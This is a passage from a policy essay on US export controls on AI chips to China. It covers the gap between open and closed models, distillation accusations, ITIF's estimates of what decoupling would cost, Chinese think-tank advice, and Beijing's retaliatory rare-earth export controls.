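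Even so, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. As an illustration, suppose that the compute behind the best models grows fourfold a year and that nothing else affects their quality. A developer with 7% of the leader's compute would then trail by about 23 months, and one that trailed by three months would have about 70% of the leader's compute. If that growth rate is right, something other than chips is closing most of the 23-month gap.

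Part of it may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. This avoids much of the costly trial and error, though it works best for developers who aren't trying to lead the field. Hu and Liu (2026) report in *How the US uses chip curbs, investment screening, entity listings* that three US agencies accused Chinese companies in September 2026 of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies acknowledged that the technique is common and legitimate, and people in the Chinese industry say the accusations have no factual basis.

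Chinese developers have also had more compute than the rules suggest. The Brookings Institution's *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* points to a robust black market in controlled chips and to the ease of renting them abroad. Washington restricted such rentals only in November 2026. A developer can also concentrate its chips on one large training run, while a richer competitor spreads its chips over many experiments and a huge number of customers. Raschka's comparison covers only models that the public can use, so a company with more compute may be further ahead with models it hasn't released.

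A country can train an excellent model and still lack the chips to serve it cheaply to everyone who wants it, or to try out many ideas for the next one. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to an official estimate Tao cites, so demand for inference alone is enormous. Xiang expects the gap between the top Chinese and American models to "persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much, but hopes China can do as well or better at making useful AI affordable.

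DeepSeek's success had already made many Americans doubt the controls. *DeepSeek*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, makes an American version of the acceleration argument, warning that the more Washington forces Chinese developers to work under constraint, the more it risks making them the leaders in cheap, energy-saving AI. Lim (2025) reports in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S.* that by March 2025 CSIS thought it unrealistic to expect a US lead of more than a year or two. But working under constraint explains only some of DeepSeek's skill. Its parent is a hedge fund that relied on AI for high-frequency trading and, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, gave DeepSeek a strong base of talent and computing infrastructure. The fund was already China's top-ranked hedge fund in 2019, three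 years before the chip controls.

Wessner (2026), in another CSIS report, *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. That seems sensible, but nobody can observe how China would have progressed without the controls, so the delay is hard to measure. With unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese developers might have caught up with American ones or passed them, in which case a three-month gap is a success for the controls. Or they might have used compute less efficiently and ended up about where they are now. The compute gap is also hard to interpret, because American companies might have built far larger data centres than Chinese ones even without export controls.

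Beijing's own decisions make the effects of US controls even harder to judge. *Nvidia CEO’s exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026) repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s piled up in Hong Kong because the Chinese side had not approved their release. In principle, that many chips running together at full speed could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned AI diffusion rule, in about two days.

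## Costs to the world economy and advice on China's response

The buildup of H200s in Hong Kong hurts both sides, since Nvidia misses out on sales and Chinese developers on computing power. Xu Qiyuan, whom China-US Focus (2025) listed as a deputy director of IWEP, thinks a much wider break would also hurt both countries. In *Managing Sino-American interdependence* (2026), Xu compares the relationship to nuclear deterrence. The two economies share production systems, innovation networks and financial markets, so a government that tried to cripple the other through full decoupling would harm its own companies and consumers. Xu calls this "mutually assured economic pain" but does not estimate its size.

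Xu Qiyuan admits that trade does not always keep the peace. Europe's energy trade with Russia did not prevent the war in Ukraine, because the dependence was lopsided, concentrated in one sector and easy to use as a weapon. Trade in advanced chips seems closer to that example than to the balanced interdependence Xu hopes for.

IWEP was worried about partial decoupling before the October 2022 controls. Jiang reports in *China state think tank sees 'targeted decoupling' in supply chains* that IWEP and another CASS institute, the National Institute for Global Strategy, listed "targeted decoupling" of supply chains among the top ten global risks for 2022. The list comes close to an institutional position. The two institutes expected the pressure to come from new American laws and from European supply-chain rules on human rights and climate. They were partly right, since the CHIPS and Science Act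 of August 2022 barred subsidy recipients from major deals that would expand Chinese chipmaking, but the October controls needed no new law.

An earlier forecast from the institute badly underestimated the risk of a trade war. In 2017 its director, Zhang Yuyan, and Niu He put the chance of a "large-scale trade war" during Donald Trump's first term below 5% (Hoyle 2021, *Mind the Gap*). The trade war began the next year. Governments sometimes start conflicts that cost them a lot, which weakens any argument that shared economic losses will restrain them.

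### Who gains when supply chains move

Some third countries may benefit from a partial break. In *China's Status as the World's Factory* (2022), Xu Qiyuan describes "small yard, high fence" as an attempt at "targeted decoupling" and asks whether Mexico, Vietnam or India could replace China in manufacturing. Mexico looks like the weakest candidate. Xu Qiyuan cites an estimate by Mary Lovely and David Xu of the Peterson Institute that US–China trade friction would raise Mexico's exports to the United States by only 3.4%.

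Xu Qiyuan compared Vietnam's and China's exports across more than 5,000 types of goods. For every 100 yuan of goods that Vietnam exports, China exports 85.5 yuan of the same kinds, while for every 100 yuan that China exports, Vietnam exports only 9.3. Xu concludes that China has little to fear. But if both figures compare the same overlap with each country's total exports, as the description suggests, they differ only because China exports about nine times as much. Vietnam's figure would be only about 11 even if it exported exactly the same mix of goods as China, and it could be 9.3 while factories were moving there.

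Xu Qiyuan notes that much of the foreign investment in Vietnam comes from mainland China, whose exports to Vietnam reached $126 billion in 2021. Xu therefore sees Vietnam as a "buffer zone" between China and the United States. If Vietnamese factories fill American orders with Chinese parts, China loses less than the trade figures suggest, and the United States remains more dependent on China than it may think.

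India is a more serious long-term rival in this account, because it relies little on Chinese parts and could build supply chains separate from China's. Xu Qiyuan blames India's slow progress mainly on religion and caste, a sweeping claim with little evidence. The points about poor infrastructure and high transport costs are easier to accept.

None of this does much to improve China's access to advanced chips. Xu Qiyuan concedes that even if India and Vietnam fail to replace China, that will not directly bring China breakthroughs in cutting-edge technology.

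### The price of a break in the chip trade

*Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, estimates how much American chipmakers would lose if the US and China decoupled. Its baseline is 2024, when China bought about $151 billion of chips and American firms supplied 50.7% of them, or $77 billion. ITIF estimates that a complete break would cost American firms all $77 billion in the first year, and it assumes smaller losses for three milder scenarios.

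| Scenario | Assumed loss of US chip sales to China | First-year loss to US firms | Gain to South Korean firms | Gain to mainland Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full break | 100% | $76.7bn | $20.6bn | $9.1bn |
| Half | 50% | $38.4bn | $10.3bn | $4.5bn |
| Quarter | 25% | $19.2bn | $5.1bn | $2.3bn |
| Entity List only | 10% | $7.7bn | $2.1bn | $0.9bn |

The percentages in the second column are assumptions, so the table does not show that the Entity List has cost American firms $7.7 billion. ITIF estimates the other countries' gains by removing American firms from each product market and scaling up everyone else's share. South Korea gains most because its firms dominate memory chips.

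With this method, ITIF assumes that a foreign chip of equal value replaces every lost American one. That may be reasonable for ordinary memory chips, but China cannot replace an advanced Nvidia processor so easily. ITIF also assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule, but Washington already uses it to stop foreign factories from filling some of these orders. So ITIF probably overestimates other countries' gains from the chips that matter most to AI.

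ITIF warns that China's own chipmakers would be among the main winners in the long run. Yet it estimates that they would gain only $11 billion of the $91 billion that American firms would lose in the tenth year, less than half as much as South Korea. The estimate holds market shares at roughly their 2022 pattern, so it leaves out most of the domestic substitution that the warning is about.

ITIF worries mainly about research. American chipmakers spend 17.7% of their revenue on it, so losing $77 billion in revenue would cut research spending by about $14 billion if the proportion stayed the same. ITIF therefore wants to keep export controls to a minimum.

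The International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that economic fragmentation could cost up to 7% of global GDP in the long term, according to the World Economic Forum (2023). In the China Daily article *More US steps on chips seen as harmful*, Ma (2023) cites an IMF figure of about 5% of GDP for the cost of technological decoupling to Asian economies. Ma does not say which countries the IMF assumed would decouple, or for how long, so the figure is hard to use. The figure need not contradict ITIF's finding that South Korean chipmakers would gain, because their customers and the rest of the Korean economy could still lose.

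Estimates of full decoupling are a poor guide to the cost of narrower controls. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* calls the October 2022 policy narrowly targeted in many ways, and ITIF also says the actual controls are limited. Scaling down the cost of a full break doesn't work either, because a ban on a tenth of the chips costs China little if they are easy to replace, but a great deal if no other chips can train a large model.

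The full estimates are still useful for assessing risk. If a narrow control raised the chance of a complete break in the chip trade by ten percentage points, its expected cost to American firms would include a tenth of the $77 billion.

Cui Fan, a trade economist at the University of International Business and Economics (UIBE) in Beijing, cites an official US review that put the value of refused licences for exports to China at $545 billion from 2018 to 2023. That is about $90 billion a year, more than all American chip sales to China in 2024. The figure may overstate the sales lost to the controls, because a buyer might have ordered less in the end, or an exporter might have applied twice or sold something else instead.

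ITIF's loss figures also leave out any security benefit, so they cannot show that the controls do more harm than good. According to the ISDP (2023), a Stockholm think tank, Jake Sullivan of the Biden administration argued that it was no longer enough "to stay only a couple of generations ahead". A government that expects AI to matter in a war could reasonably give up $77 billion in sales to keep its lead. But Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead sets no stopping point, since a lead can always be larger. Xu Qiyuan wants security policies to be "proportionate" but does not say how much cost a given gain in security would justify.

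### Self-reliance, openness or retaliation

Chinese scholars were already giving much the same advice before the chip controls. Hoyle found that they often recommended more self-reliance together with continued opening to the world. In 2022, Xu Qiyuan similarly advised China to upgrade its industries, stay open, cooperate with any willing American state or company, and draw countries such as Vietnam into its production network. Xu argues that a country keeps its place in supply chains mainly through its own competitiveness and cannot do so mainly by suppressing competitors, which is also a criticism of Washington.

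Xu Qiyuan criticises India for protecting and subsidising backward domestic producers, and says Latin America has shown that import substitution fails. This argument may be awkward for Beijing, because China's chip policy also subsidises producers that lag behind foreign ones. China has a better reason to do so, since Washington won't let it buy some of the best foreign products, but it runs a similar risk of propping up weak firms.

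Self-reliance could also reduce the mutual pain that Xu Qiyuan counts on to keep the peace. In a 2026 Dutch government-funded study of Chinese export controls led by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues, Douglas Fuller describes Huawei's effort to build a supply chain that sanctions cannot disrupt. Fuller suggests that a more capable Chinese technology sector may support further decoupling. Companies that no longer need American suppliers have less reason to object when trade with them stops.

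Gao Lingyun of CASS argued for self-reliance more combatively on 16 January 2025, four days before Biden left office. In *China to probe US exports of legacy chips* (2025), a Global Times article, Gao said the administration's latest measures showed Washington abusing its dominant position to contain China, and that China would maintain its strategic focus and improve its technological competitiveness. The newspaper identifies Gao only as a CASS expert, so the comment cannot be treated as an IWEP view, and it stays close to the official line. Beijing was evidently preparing to do more than focus on competitiveness, since the same article reports that the Commerce Ministry was weighing complaints about cheap, subsidised American chips and promised stronger export controls of its own.

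*U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures*, by economists outside IWEP, advises Beijing to improve relations with America's allies, trade more with developing countries, keep talking to Washington and invest in science. They think disagreements with allies and pressure from American business will slow Washington down.

Lu, the Peking University professor who wants a closed domestic chip supply chain, also uses a nuclear comparison, but draws a different lesson from it than Xu Qiyuan does. Lu argues that each country has a weapon, because America controls much of the supply of chips and China much of the demand, and that China should use its market to retaliate and bargain. By the figures Lu cites, China accounted for 34.6% of world chip sales in 2021. ITIF puts China's share of demand at 24% in 2024, though it may be counting differently.

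Lu overstates this leverage by pointing to Qualcomm and Nvidia, which Lu says get more than 70% of their operating income from China. Based on ITIF's figures, American chipmakers as a whole got about 24% of their revenue there in 2024. That is still enough to make them lobby hard against a complete break with China.

Lu also wants China to be able to threaten to cut off chip supplies. Chinese factories would first replace American equipment with Japanese, South Korean, European or Chinese machines, and then replace all foreign machines, starting with those for 28-nanometre chips, an older kind common in cars. If Washington blocked the most advanced 20% of products, Beijing could block the other 80%. This would require a much larger share of world production than China had when Lu wrote, and the threat would give carmakers a reason to find other suppliers. Replacing American chips would also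 leave China with fewer purchases it could threaten to stop.

Events in 2025 are better evidence that retaliation can work. In April, China put seven categories of medium and heavy rare earths under export controls, according to Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025). These metals are used in magnets, electronics and weapons. By the end of May, the US government had told three chip-design software companies to suspend services to Chinese customers, a step that foreign media linked to slow rare-earth shipments.

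At talks in London in June, China agreed to approve qualified export licences, and the United States agreed to remove a series of restrictions. In Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, Cui says this was probably the first time Washington had responded in negotiations to Beijing's complaints about US export controls. Washington had previously insisted that the controls were purely a security matter.

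The truce was brief. In September Washington added 23 Chinese companies to the Entity List and then issued the affiliates rule. Rare earths had given Beijing bargaining power, but they did not stop Washington from expanding the controls.

### China's own export controls

On 9 October 2025 Beijing responded to the affiliates rule with a similar 50% ownership rule and, for the first time, extended its export controls to goods made abroad. A foreign product on China's list would need a Chinese licence if specified Chinese rare-earth materials made up 0.1% or more of its value, or $10 of a $10,000 component. China also claimed control over some goods made abroad with its rare-earth technology, essentially the same approach as the American foreign direct product rule.

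Cui defends all this as reciprocal and restrained. China controls just over 900 items, while the United States controls more than 3,000. China had 82 organisations on its control list when the United States had about 1,100 from mainland China on its Entity List. The usual American threshold for foreign goods is 25% or 10% controlled American content, but in October 2022 Washington set it at zero for some advanced computing and chipmaking items going to China.

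These comparisons support Cui's argument, but a short list can do a lot of damage if it covers a chokepoint. Feng and colleagues say the October additions completed China's control of the rare-earth raw materials critical to military and chip production.

Cui also stresses that the rare-earth rules do not single out any country, whereas American rules name China. Cui cites a critic at the Council on Foreign Relations who argues that covering every country made the rare-earth rules an escalation. The American equivalent would be to require a licence for every sale worldwide of any chip made with US technology. Washington had come fairly close to that for advanced AI chips with the diffusion rule, which it had abandoned five months earlier. Still, a rule that covers every country can hurt many that had no part in the dispute.

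American officials complained that Beijing could not have written such complex rules in two weeks. Cui agrees that Beijing had been preparing for years, and cites a 2019 Communist Party decision to develop laws that apply abroad. So the affiliates rule explains the timing of the October measures better than their content.

China's rare-earth controls fit the theory that Xu Xiujun of IWEP applied to American power in 2021. Beijing controls a central node in the supply chain, and its licensing system lets it see who wants rare earths and refuse to supply them. Qiao-Franco and colleagues conclude that China built its export-control system in response to what it saw as American weaponisation of interdependence, and that the system's main purpose is now deterrence and coercion. Many of IWEP's objections to American controls therefore also apply to Chinese ones, though Beijing can fairly reply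 that Washington weaponised interdependence first.

Xu Qiyuan comes close to saying this. The 2026 essay warns that "either side" would hurt itself by cutting supply chains and calls for interdependence to be a stabiliser "rather than a weapon", though it does not mention rare earths. That standard would probably allow China to refuse a licence to a weapons maker, but it is much harder to reconcile with withholding supplies from civilian factories to win concessions on chips.

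Beijing has so far been cautious in restricting rare earths. *China's Strategic Design and Cautious Calibration of Rare Earth Leverage* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, says China adjusts the flow of rare earths to manage disputes and avoids irreversible restrictions. Tighter restrictions would push buyers to find other sources. Qiao-Franco and colleagues already advise European governments to diversify their supply of critical minerals or bring it home where the risk of depending on China is intolerable, and warn that this will be expensive.
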